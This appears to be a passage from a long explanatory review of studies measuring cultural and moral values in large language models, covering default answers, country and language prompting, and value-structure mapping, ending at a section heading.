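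Giving a model an occupation instead of a country doesn't remove its lean toward self-expression values. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026), five openly available models answered the ten questions as members of 234 occupations. Averaged across the models, the answers for most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side, concentrated around Protestant Europe. Answers for design and counselling were deep inside that region, while those for accounting and cybersecurity moved toward the secular side and those for religion and theology moved toward the traditional side. If the pharmacist's daughter tells a chatbot her job but not her country, the values in its answers may therefore shift a little, but probably not as far as her parents' values.

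### A lean inside Europe

Country averages can't show whether a model resembles everyone in a country or only some of its people. To examine this, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) at Ghent University compared ten commercial models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023–24, in 29 European countries and Israel, in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers asked each model each of 47 questions on values and opinions 20 times, without assigning it a country or role, and took its most common answer to each question. They then applied the formula above to each respondent, replacing the country's average with that person's answer.

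Average similarity between the models' default answers and the national survey responses ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. Similarity was highest for Swedes and lowest for Bulgarians. The gap between them was 0.09, equivalent to about nine-tenths of a point on every ten-point question. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored higher than Balkan and Baltic ones.

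Differences within countries followed a similar pattern. People with more education and income were closer to the models, and religious people were further away. The gap between Protestants and Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians was 0.051, and the gap between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income was 0.039. The models therefore resemble the "educated" and "rich" of WEIRD among individual Europeans as well as among countries.

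A respondent's country alone explained between 7.3 percent (for Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual scores. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, together explained about as much. Country and these characteristics combined explained between 27.8 and 42.8 percent, leaving most of the variation unexplained. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of social groups, the gaps between countries hardly changed, so differences in that mix explain little of the gaps.

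The choice of questions mattered more. The survey includes 21 of Schwartz's short portraits, which ask about general values, but many of its other questions are about public issues such as gender equality and same-sex couples. On the portraits alone, country explained much less of the variation for most of the models. This fits evidence from human samples that societies share a common core of value priorities. Much of the models' apparent Western lean may therefore be in opinions about current issues rather than in general values.

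### Answers near the middle

Choosing the midpoint of the scale can raise a model's similarity score, because the midpoint is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest average similarities in the Ghent study, both tended to do this. Wightman and colleagues found that differences in how extreme people's answers were could not explain their main results, though these differences may account for part of the pattern in those two models.

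The same tendency may explain a finding in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025). Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to ten models, five American and five Chinese, for 20 countries in 20 languages. Every prompt told the model to be an average person from a named country, so this was not a pure test of defaults, but naming the country changed the answers little. The models' scores for all 20 countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, while the real countries were much more spread out.

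A country whose answers are close to the world average can look well represented by accident. India would have ranked first on raw distance. Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each country's distance from the world average by the models' distance from that country. A model that always gave the world average would score 1 for every country. The United States scored highest, at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13 and Japan at 1.03. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59, so for most countries the models' answers were further from the country's own answers than the world average was. Chinese models also matched the United States better than they matched China.

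A model can score near the middle of a scale without having moderate cultural values. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), which used a cross-national survey of managers, reported that models' ratings showed some tendencies regardless of which value a question concerned. In English, the models' answers differed significantly from American managers' on every dimension. On five dimensions, including gender equality and loyalty to family or organisation, the models' answers fell on the opposite side of the neutral point from the managers'. If a model tends to give certain numbers whatever the question, some of its apparent culture comes from how it uses the scale.

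### Less WEIRD answers and human rights

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, used World Values Survey answers from five older models to examine what else might change if developers removed a model's lean towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. They ranked countries by similarity to each model and correlated that ranking with how WEIRD the countries are. A correlation of zero would mean no lean. Three of the five models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, and the majority verdict was used. On a sample of 150 answers, these verdicts agreed with human ones 91 percent of the time.

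| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Correlation with "Democratic" | Violations, Universal Declaration (%) | Violations, Southeast Asian declaration (%) | Violations, Arab charter (%) | Violations, African charter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
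| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violate human rights, mostly on gender and equality. Some models agreed, for example, that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. GPT-3.5 answered that a man is never justified in beating his wife, as did 91 percent of New Zealanders but only 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajik opinion on this question would be less WEIRD but worse on human rights.

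The overall trend is much less clear. GPT-3.5 and Qwen had nearly the same violation rate under the Universal Declaration, although GPT-3.5 was far more WEIRD, and Llama 3 did worse than Qwen. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM had slightly fewer violations than GPT-3.5. The three judges also rated their own answers, which may have biased the verdicts. BLOOM was also a weaker model than the others. If it sometimes answered almost at random, it would look less WEIRD and agree with more discriminatory statements without having learned any culture's values. Five models are too few to separate these explanations.

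The study shows that distance from Western opinion is a poor measure of quality by itself. The regional charters also commit their signatories to equality, so rejecting violence against wives is not simply a Western default.

### How wording and format change the answers

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model's answer to a survey question reflects something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged this assumption with five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied only the presentation of 180 questions with a four-point scale. They listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and had the models reply with either the number of an option or its full text.

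For comparison, they calculated how much 15 countries differ on the same questions and found a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a point on a four-point question. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. In the worked example above, if a new format moved the model's answer on God from 4 to 7 and on divorce from 9 to 5, the gap between countries A and B would shrink from 0.32 to 0.05.

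Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly by having the models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as long-term and short-term thinking. Asking for reasons before the rating moved the average preference between long-term and short-term thinking by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Describing the judge as a career coach, a job applicant or a hiring manager also changed the results.

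Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues made the model choose a side, it again favoured some countries. When they added "no preference" to the scale, it chose that option in every comparison, so all eleven countries came out equal.

A model's forced choice may be at least as revealing as its neutral answer, because many real requests leave no neutral option. Advice to the daughter, for example, will usually favour either the job abroad or the pharmacy. But a researcher who reports only one of the two answers will mislead readers.

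Researchers in this field often force models to choose an answer because many models otherwise don't. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on a political quiz of 62 statements, each with four answer options and no midpoint. Without pressure to choose, four models gave no valid answers, and even the model that answered most often failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of these invalid replies, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides. Researchers got more valid answers by adding instructions, in one case a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job.

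Röttger and colleagues then rephrased the opening question in ten ways with the same meaning, such as asking for a "view" instead of an "opinion". An early Mistral model contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. The largest shifts this caused on the quiz's map were greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the models wrote short opinion pieces instead of choosing options, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and neither ever switched the other way. This one-way change suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

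### What survives averaging

Defenders of the surveys reply that averages are reliable even though single answers are noisy. Röttger and colleagues' own data partly support this, since both models stayed in the same quarter of the political map under all ten phrasings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on a similar finding by David Rozado, that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. Khan and colleagues also say that their results do not make cultural surveys of models fundamentally invalid.

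Nguyen and Ahmad provide the best test, because they measured the noise and the lean together. They asked each question in 30 wordings, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each of a neutral, friendly and combative tone, and repeated one wording with different random seeds. For each model and question they computed

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where the top adds up the variation from random sampling and from wording, and the bottom is the variation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent. Tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. Yet averaging over the ten neutral wordings still put every model they could place in the self-expression half.

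The signal in the ratio behind the 42 percent figure is how much the models differ from one another. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer to a question, the signal would be close to zero and the ratio could be very high, even though the lean was obvious. The result is therefore strong evidence against ranking models by culture, or calling one Canadian and another Dutch, but much weaker evidence against a lean that they share.

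Averaging over many wordings reduces random errors but does not reduce a bias common to all of them. If each wording moved a model by about one unit at random, the average over 30 wordings would typically be off by only about 0.2 units (1/√30). But Nguyen and Ahmad found that friendly and combative tones both tended to push models toward the secular, self-expressive corner, whereas random errors would have no consistent direction. Nguyen and Ahmad and Wightman and colleagues also asked everything in English, so averaging could not remove any effect of the language.

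Missing answers cause a similar problem. One Llama model refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer, many of them controversial. Societies differ most on these topics, so leaving them out could hide part of a model's lean, but forcing a model to answer could create a lean that was not there before.

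Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make it less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the importance of God with "the role of God", the item became the least reliable of the ten, and its reliability recovered when they restored the original wording.

This evidence supports only the broad claim that, when the prompt names no country, most tested models answer English survey questions more like wealthy Western populations than like most others, especially on religion, sexuality and family. Their answers vary too much with the prompt to support a more precise comparison.

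### Default answers and implicit learning

These surveys test finished assistants, so they can't show whether a Western answer comes from pretraining or post-training. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data explains the Western lean, because models made for Chinese and Arabic speakers did not answer more like those populations. But this is weak evidence, since AceGPT, the Arabic model, refused questions and so could not be compared with any population, and Chinese developers may also train on a lot of English.

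A model's training data may also include the survey itself. The WVS has published its questions and results for decades, and Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because researchers had used it less for testing models. The problem is smaller for default answers than for answers about a named country, because memorizing every country's average doesn't determine which one a model gives when the prompt names no country. Still, a model may give a familiar answer to a familiar question, and that answer may have little to do with how the model behaves in other contexts.

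A deeper limit is that questionnaires mainly test what Leibo and colleagues call explicit norms, and hardly test implicit ones. A model that agrees that making one's parents proud is a worthy goal has stated an attitude, but its answer doesn't show whether it has learned when a daughter should phone them, what she should leave unsaid, or how long she should wait before refusing.

A single set of default answers also can't be used to test the shared structure claim, because testing it requires correlations across many respondents, or the cultural knowledge claim, because testing it requires prompts that name a country.

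Surveys of models' default answers help test the shared-norms view, which predicts answers closer to the value ranking common to most societies, against the regional view, which predicts answers closer to the West's. The results so far favour the regional view on contested social issues. They leave the question open for general values, because most of these studies compared models' answers only with those of individual countries. A direct test would have a model rank Schwartz's ten values many times, in several languages, and compare the result with the common ranking and each country's ranking.

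## Whether models can answer for another country or in another language

A user can ask a chatbot about a particular society's values in several ways. In the case of the pharmacist's daughter, they could ask how most people in Jordan would judge her if she took the job abroad. They could tell the model to answer as a Jordanian, then ask whether she should go. Or they could ask in Arabic whether she should go, without mentioning a country.

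Researchers often treat estimating a country's views, role-playing someone from that country, and answering in its language as interchangeable tasks, but a model can do well at one and badly at another. If a model estimates what Jordanians think, researchers can check its answer against a survey of the population. If it role-plays a Jordanian, a poor answer could come from ignorance about Jordan or from a return to the way the model usually answers. Asking a question in Arabic helps only if the model treats the language as a clue about the user, and it is a weak clue because people speak Arabic from Morocco to Iraq, and many people in Ghana would write in English. Estimation is therefore the most direct test of the claim that models have cultural knowledge.

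### Estimating a country's moral values

In an early study, *Knowledge of Cultural Moral Norms in Large Language Models* (2023), Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu tested whether models trained on English text could predict how people in dozens of countries judged things like divorce. The models did worse at this than at predicting the norms of English speakers. Further training on survey data improved the estimates for other countries but made the models somewhat less accurate about English-speaking norms.

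In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) also compared how much moral scores varied between countries in the models and in surveys. They checked whether both produced the same groups of countries, and asked the models to compare countries directly. The models tended to understate the differences between countries, and their answers matched the surveys poorly.

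*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, reports a much larger test. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate the statements in a revised moral foundations questionnaire, on a scale from one to five. The questionnaire covers care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

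The models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models rated care and authority too high in Western countries. They rated equality and purity too low in most countries, especially less Western ones. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

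To measure the error for a whole country, the researchers used the distance

d = √ Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²

where mₖ is the model's estimate for foundation k, hₖ is the average human answer, and the sum runs over all six foundations. This one number can hide very different mistakes. Suppose a model's estimates for a country are 0.4 points too low on every foundation. The distance is 0.98, although the model has ranked the country's moral concerns perfectly. If it is instead 0.4 points too high on three foundations and 0.4 too low on the other three, the distance is again 0.98, but now the ranking may be badly wrong.

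The distinction matters because score levels are hard to compare between countries. When a model underestimates how morally concerned Nigerians are, it may partly be failing to predict how Nigerians fill in questionnaires. But a general habit of agreeing strongly can't be the whole explanation, because the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity, and such a habit would not produce errors in opposite directions.

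Zewail and colleagues say the models "stereotype" non-Western populations, meaning that the models make predictable errors about them. They had in mind a psychological bias: people tend to overestimate good traits in groups like their own and underestimate them in others. In everyday use, a stereotype is more often an exaggeration, such as overstating a religious country's concern with purity. These models mostly understated that concern.

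To check the main result, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and asked the models the questions in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. The pattern also appeared in data from 63 countries when the researchers used a different theory of morality, based on forms of cooperation such as helping family and returning favours.

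The main human sample came from the internet, so it probably over-represents educated and well-connected people. Wightman, Bied and De Bie found that models' default answers are closest to those of educated Europeans. If models also answer most like educated people elsewhere, a more representative sample might have made them look worse. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that estimates may be more accurate for countries with a freer press. His examples were the Netherlands and Sweden, which are also rich and Western, so a free press may not be the cause.

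### Answering as a person from a country

In the best-known study of country prompting, Tao and colleagues (2024) told five OpenAI models to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They then measured how far each set of answers fell from that country's position on Inglehart and Welzel's map.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer (%) |
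|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0 |

Naming the country in the prompt closed about 12 percent of the average gap for GPT-3 and 35 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's remaining gap was roughly as large as the one between its default position and Uruguay's.

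There were large changes in both directions around this average. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so GPT-4o's answers as a Jordanian were close to those of actual Jordanians. For Finland, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, because GPT-4o's default answers already nearly matched those of Finns and moved away when it was asked to answer as one. The distance rose similarly for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

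The Finnish result is hard to explain if the model has detailed knowledge of Finland. One explanation is that naming any country leads the model to give more distinctive answers, so it changes even answers that were already right. This would improve accuracy for countries whose answers are far from the model's default and reduce it for countries whose answers are close, which matches the results.

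Newer models can still have trouble answering as people from another country would. When Abels and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 to answer as an average person from various countries, its answers moved toward each country's position on the map but consistently stopped short of it. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), GPT-5 and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 gave answers close to those of Americans. Neither naming China nor asking in Chinese brought them acceptably close to Chinese answers. The older GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4.1 could match either country reasonably well, so a more capable model does not necessarily respond better to country prompting.

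### Four ways of mentioning a country

How the prompt mentions the country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They used 13 pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Jordan, English with Kenya and French with Canada. They asked each question in the paired language in four versions. The first didn't mention the country. For Jordan, the other three added "I am from Jordan", asked the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or asked how someone from Jordan would answer.

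For each answer they computed

alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where B is the model's answer in English with no country named, R is its answer to the new prompt, H is the spread of real people's answers, and d is a distance from 0 to 1. A positive number means the prompt moved the model toward the people it was supposed to match.

| Model | Language only | "I am from ..." | Answer as if from ... | How would someone from ... answer? |
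|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models did best when predicting another person's answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better at prediction than at role-play in all 13 pairings, although Gemini gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction questions. These two models evidently have some information about other countries that they do not fully use in role-play, so a study that tests only role-play will underestimate how much information they have.

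The gains are still modest. Even GPT-5.4's predictions reduced its starting distance of 0.343 by only about a fifth. No model could have reduced the distance to zero, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with the whole spread of opinion in a country. If half of a population says yes and half says no, either answer leaves a distance of 0.5. Some of the remaining distance therefore comes from disagreement among people, not model error.

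The gains also depended on the country and the topic. They were largest for Jordan in three models, and were also large for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. Gains for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were small, at 0.010 to 0.025 for GPT-5.4's predictions, and Qwen's predictions for all three moved away from real opinion. The models' default answers were already fairly close to opinion in these countries, which partly explains the small gains. Religion was the easiest topic for every model. Questions about trust in institutions, elections and corruption were much harder.

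When the daughter tells a chatbot that she is from Jordan, she is using the "I am from" version, which had little effect on GPT-5.4. It isn't clear that this version should have a larger effect. Many people who ask for advice do not want the average opinion of people in their country, and a Jordanian who wants to leave home may be especially unlikely to want it. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how far a model should adapt.

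The study also included three smaller models built for particular languages. When Jais, an Arabic model, was asked to predict Arab opinion, its answers moved slightly away from it (−0.022), while those of the four large models all moved toward it. Airavata, a Hindi model, did about as well as Claude on India, and a Russian model from Yandex was worse than all four large models at predicting Russian answers. The Arabic and Russian models have only eight billion parameters, so their weak results may reflect their size more than the value of local training.

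### Asking in another language

Changing only the language changed the models' answers by more than half as much as role-play did, but for three of the four models the changes did not on average bring the answers closer to those of people who speak the language (language-only column in the table). This gives little support to the idea that a model that learned Arabic from Arab writers would express Arab values when it writes Arabic.

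Older models behaved similarly. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word and had multilingual models fill the gap in 13 languages. The models captured some differences in values between cultures, but these matched the surveys only weakly, according to the summary in *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world*. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language and sometimes quite different ones in another. A model's size made more difference than which company built it.

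The strongest claim for a language effect concerns English and Chinese. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, tests from cultural psychology. The tests measure whether people see themselves as independent or as part of a group, and whether they explain events by looking at individual things or at the whole situation. If a colleague snaps at someone, for example, an analytic thinker blames her temper, while a holistic thinker considers what kind of day she was having. Both models gave more group-minded and holistic answers in Chinese than in English, just as Chinese people tend to give more such answers than Americans.

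Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute this. They point out that the original tests had as few as four items per task and covered only two models. Because Lu and colleagues had not released their exact questions, Sun and Wang wrote their own, with 30 to 60 items per task, and gave them to eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. They found no overall effect of language in any of four tasks. The journal that published the original study declined their reply, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the conclusions.

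Neither side has a decisive case. One of Sun and Wang's tasks told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could easily hide any effect of the language itself. They also required a reason for each answer, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had shown that asking for reasons can change a model's preferences. Individual models did respond to language in seven of the 32 combinations of model and task, when chance alone would produce one or two. But Sun and Wang do show that the effect is inconsistent. GPT responded to language in two tasks, ERNIE in one, and Claude, Gemini and Grok in none. If models took on a stable Chinese outlook whenever they wrote Chinese, the effect should have been more regular.

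Language may matter more for some subjects. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged a friend's depression to be more severe, and recommended a therapist more readily, when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. An earlier study found the same difference in people. Telling the models to take on a cultural role also changed their judgements, though the size of the change varied by model.

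Even if a model's answers changed consistently with the language of the question, that would not show that it had learned the values of the people who speak that language. Osmonbekov (2026) describes research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, took positions closer to the Chinese government's when asked in Chinese. A study in Nature also found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and influences what models say about China. A model that answers differently in Chinese may therefore be reflecting what the government publishes, which can differ a good deal from what people in China think about matters such as family life.

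### Compression across languages

In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested many more languages. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, to rate how justifiable 13 kinds of behaviour are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the wording of the original surveys in each language, asked every question ten times, and never named a country. They calculated each country's score by averaging the answers in the languages its survey had used, weighted by each language's use.

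The answers varied considerably between languages, but the groups of languages with similar answers did not match language families. The scores came closest to real opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries.

Vicario and colleagues then asked whether the model keeps countries as far apart as they really are. For each pair of countries they computed

Δ = d(survey) − d(model)

where each d is the typical difference between the two countries' scores across the questions. A positive Δ means that the model makes the countries look more similar than their people are. The positive values were mostly for pairs of one WEIRD and one non-WEIRD country. Pairs within either group tended to end up slightly further apart, unless they shared a language.

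Some of this compression follows from the method. The surveys in Egypt, Iraq and Morocco used only Arabic, so the three countries get the same scores whatever the model has learned about them. English accounts for 86 percent of Kenya's score, which automatically makes it resemble Britain's. But shared languages can't explain the compression between countries with no language in common, and the amount of compression varied a great deal by subject.

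| Subject | Behaviours | GPT-4o-mini compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Civic dishonesty | Claiming benefits wrongly, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Stricter, with almost no variation between countries |
| Personal and bioethical questions | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Much less variation, with answers near the range of WEIRD countries and larger errors elsewhere |
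| Public order | Suicide, prostitution, death penalty | No clear pattern |
| Political violence | Political violence | More accepting, with more variation between countries |

Most of the compression of differences between WEIRD and other countries came from the personal and bioethical questions, including those on sexuality and family, where models' default answers lean most clearly toward Western views. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the errors. It describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but also describes its answers as collapsing toward the WEIRD range, where people accept these behaviours more, which would make the model more permissive. The results therefore support a loss of variety but do not establish whether someone asking about divorce in Arabic gets an answer that is too strict or too lenient by local standards. The paper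 is also inconsistent about public order, describing a steady shift outside WEIRD countries in one place and no strong distortion in another.

On the civic questions, people in many countries show some tolerance for dodging a bus fare, but GPT-4o-mini condemned it in nearly every language. Developers train assistants not to encourage wrongdoing, so this severity may come from post-training rather than any society's norms. The results on political violence are odder, since people nearly everywhere reject it. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model's answers depend on how serious an act it interprets the phrase to mean, which could vary with the translation.

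### Knowledge or stereotype

Most of these studies report partial success, which could come from a model with real but incomplete knowledge of other countries or from one with a few crude ideas about regions. An invented example shows why the usual scores can't distinguish the two. Suppose a survey question is how important God is in people's lives, and each country's result is given as its distance above or below the world average. When no country is named, the model's default answer is −2.

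| Country | Real score | Model with muted knowledge | Model with a regional stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (Middle East) | +3 | +0.5 | +2 |
| D (Middle East) | +1 | −0.5 | +2 |
| E (Western Europe) | −2 | −2 | −2 |

For each country, the model with muted knowledge moves halfway from its default answer to the right one. The model with the regional stereotype gives every Middle Eastern country the same score. Giving the default answer for all three countries would produce an average error of 2.67 points. Muted knowledge reduces that error to 1.33, and the stereotype reduces it to 0.67. The stereotype therefore counts as the larger improvement, even though only the model with muted knowledge has learned that C is more religious than D.

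The informative comparisons are therefore between countries that outsiders tend to lump together. A model that has learned countries' actual values should correctly rank Jordan against Morocco, or Finland against Sweden, on questions where they differ. It should also predict responses accurately where a country departs from its reputation. It should be tested on surveys published after its training ended, since it could have memorised older ones.

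In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's predictions put countries in broadly the right order on religion, with the Arab countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Britain well below, so the model does not simply predict that every foreigner is more religious. But on trust in institutions, it missed the unusually high trust that people in China report, and it predicted far more trust in India than Indians report. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, when they are less optimistic. The closest the study comes to a test among similar countries is Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where the model gained very little. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models have a coarse but useful picture of some cultures, which seems right, since they handle well-known contrasts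 much better than fine ones.

Compression was more common than exaggeration, both in Mohammadi and colleagues' work and on most of Vicario and colleagues' questions, so this evidence does not show that the models exaggerate in general. A model can do both at once, by making a country too similar to the West overall and too similar to its neighbours in particular. The best single test would be a full comparison of neighbouring countries on questions where they differ, but none of these studies reports one.

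### Whether better prompts recover hidden knowledge

The models might know more than a simple country prompt brings out. Prediction works better than role-play, which suggests that they know at least a little more. Abels and colleagues tried 14 wordings of the country prompt. Some asked the model to predict, some told it to answer from the gut, and one warned it against "AI neutrality". The wording made only a modest difference, so if the models do know much more, rephrasing the prompt does not seem to bring it out.

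They then tried a different approach, which they call value personas. For each country, they turned real WVS respondents' answers to the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map into short descriptions beginning with "You", one set per person. Those for a respondent in Ghana might describe someone who considers God very important and wants children to learn obedience. The model answered 35 other survey questions as each person, and the researchers averaged its answers to get a prediction for the country. They tested ten countries, nine of them from the edges of the map, where opinion is most distinctive.

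Value personas predicted national averages better than country prompting for most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest for countries that appear little in training data, such as Ghana, and it held in models of every size from several companies. Value personas also outperformed descriptions based on age, sex and education.

This is an advance for anyone simulating surveys, but it is weak evidence that the models had already learned about Ghana, because the personas supply what Ghanaians told interviewers. The models infer a person's likely views on, say, working mothers from her views on God and obedience. That inference depends more on how values relate to one another than on knowledge of particular countries. Adding the person's nationality to a value persona helped only modestly, which fits this reading.

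The models also inferred too much from a respondent's answer. Someone who opposes homosexuality, for example, need not be conservative about everything. Predictions were worse when descriptions gave only the answer than when they also cautioned the model against reading too much into it. Without that caution, the models linked attitudes more closely than real people's answers support, an error that stereotypes could produce.

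The answers from value personas were still less varied than people's. Abels and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the probability pₖ of each answer option rₖ to

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β rₖ)

where a larger T spreads the answers out and β keeps their average where it was. Because the average doesn't change, this calibration makes a simulated population look more realistic without making the estimate of a country's opinion any more accurate.

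A fairer test of hidden knowledge would build the personas from the model's own predictions of how people in Ghana answer the ten map questions, instead of from real respondents' answers. If those personas worked nearly as well as the ones based on real respondents, that would mean the model had knowledge about Ghana that a plain country prompt didn't elicit. If they worked no better than the plain prompt, that would mean the model lacked the knowledge.

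## Whether models reproduce the common pattern of relations among values

To test the shared structure claim, researchers need many sets of answers from the same model, with the model answering as a different person each time. The test considers only the correlations between values, so a model could pass even if it overstated how much every person values adventure.

### From answers to a map

The procedure is much the same as for human samples. The model rates how much each of the 57 short portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire resembles the person it is playing, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Each of the nineteen values has three portraits, and its score is the average of their ratings. The researchers repeat this several hundred times and compute the correlation between every pair of values across the runs.

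Multidimensional scaling, the mapping technique behind the human circle, turns these correlations into distances on a flat map. Because only the distances matter, two identical patterns can produce maps that are rotated, mirrored or different in size. Procrustes analysis, which takes its name from a bandit in Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit a bed, removes these differences. It shifts, turns and resizes the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human one, and then adds up the remaining gaps:

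mismatch = Σ ‖hᵢ − mᵢ‖²

Here hᵢ is the position of value i on the human map, and mᵢ is its position on the adjusted model map. When the maps are scaled to a standard size, the result ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1.

Four values are enough to show how this behaves: self-direction, benevolence, conformity and power, in order around the circle. Suppose, as a simplification, that neighbours have a correlation of 0 and opposites a correlation of −1. A common way to convert a correlation r into a distance is √(2(1 − r)), which gives 1.41 for neighbours and 2 for opposites, so the human map is a square. The table gives the mismatch for four possible model maps.

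| Model's map | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| The same square, upside down and twice as large | 0 |
| Right order, but self-direction and conformity only half as far apart | 0.10 |
| Right order, but self-direction and conformity both at the centre | 0.50 |
| Benevolence and conformity swapped | 0.75 |

The measure rises much more when the values are in the wrong order than when the proportions are wrong. Squashing a full circle of nineteen evenly spaced values to half its width would also give 0.10. Nineteen values placed at random would give about 0.92 on average.

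### Three hundred simulated people

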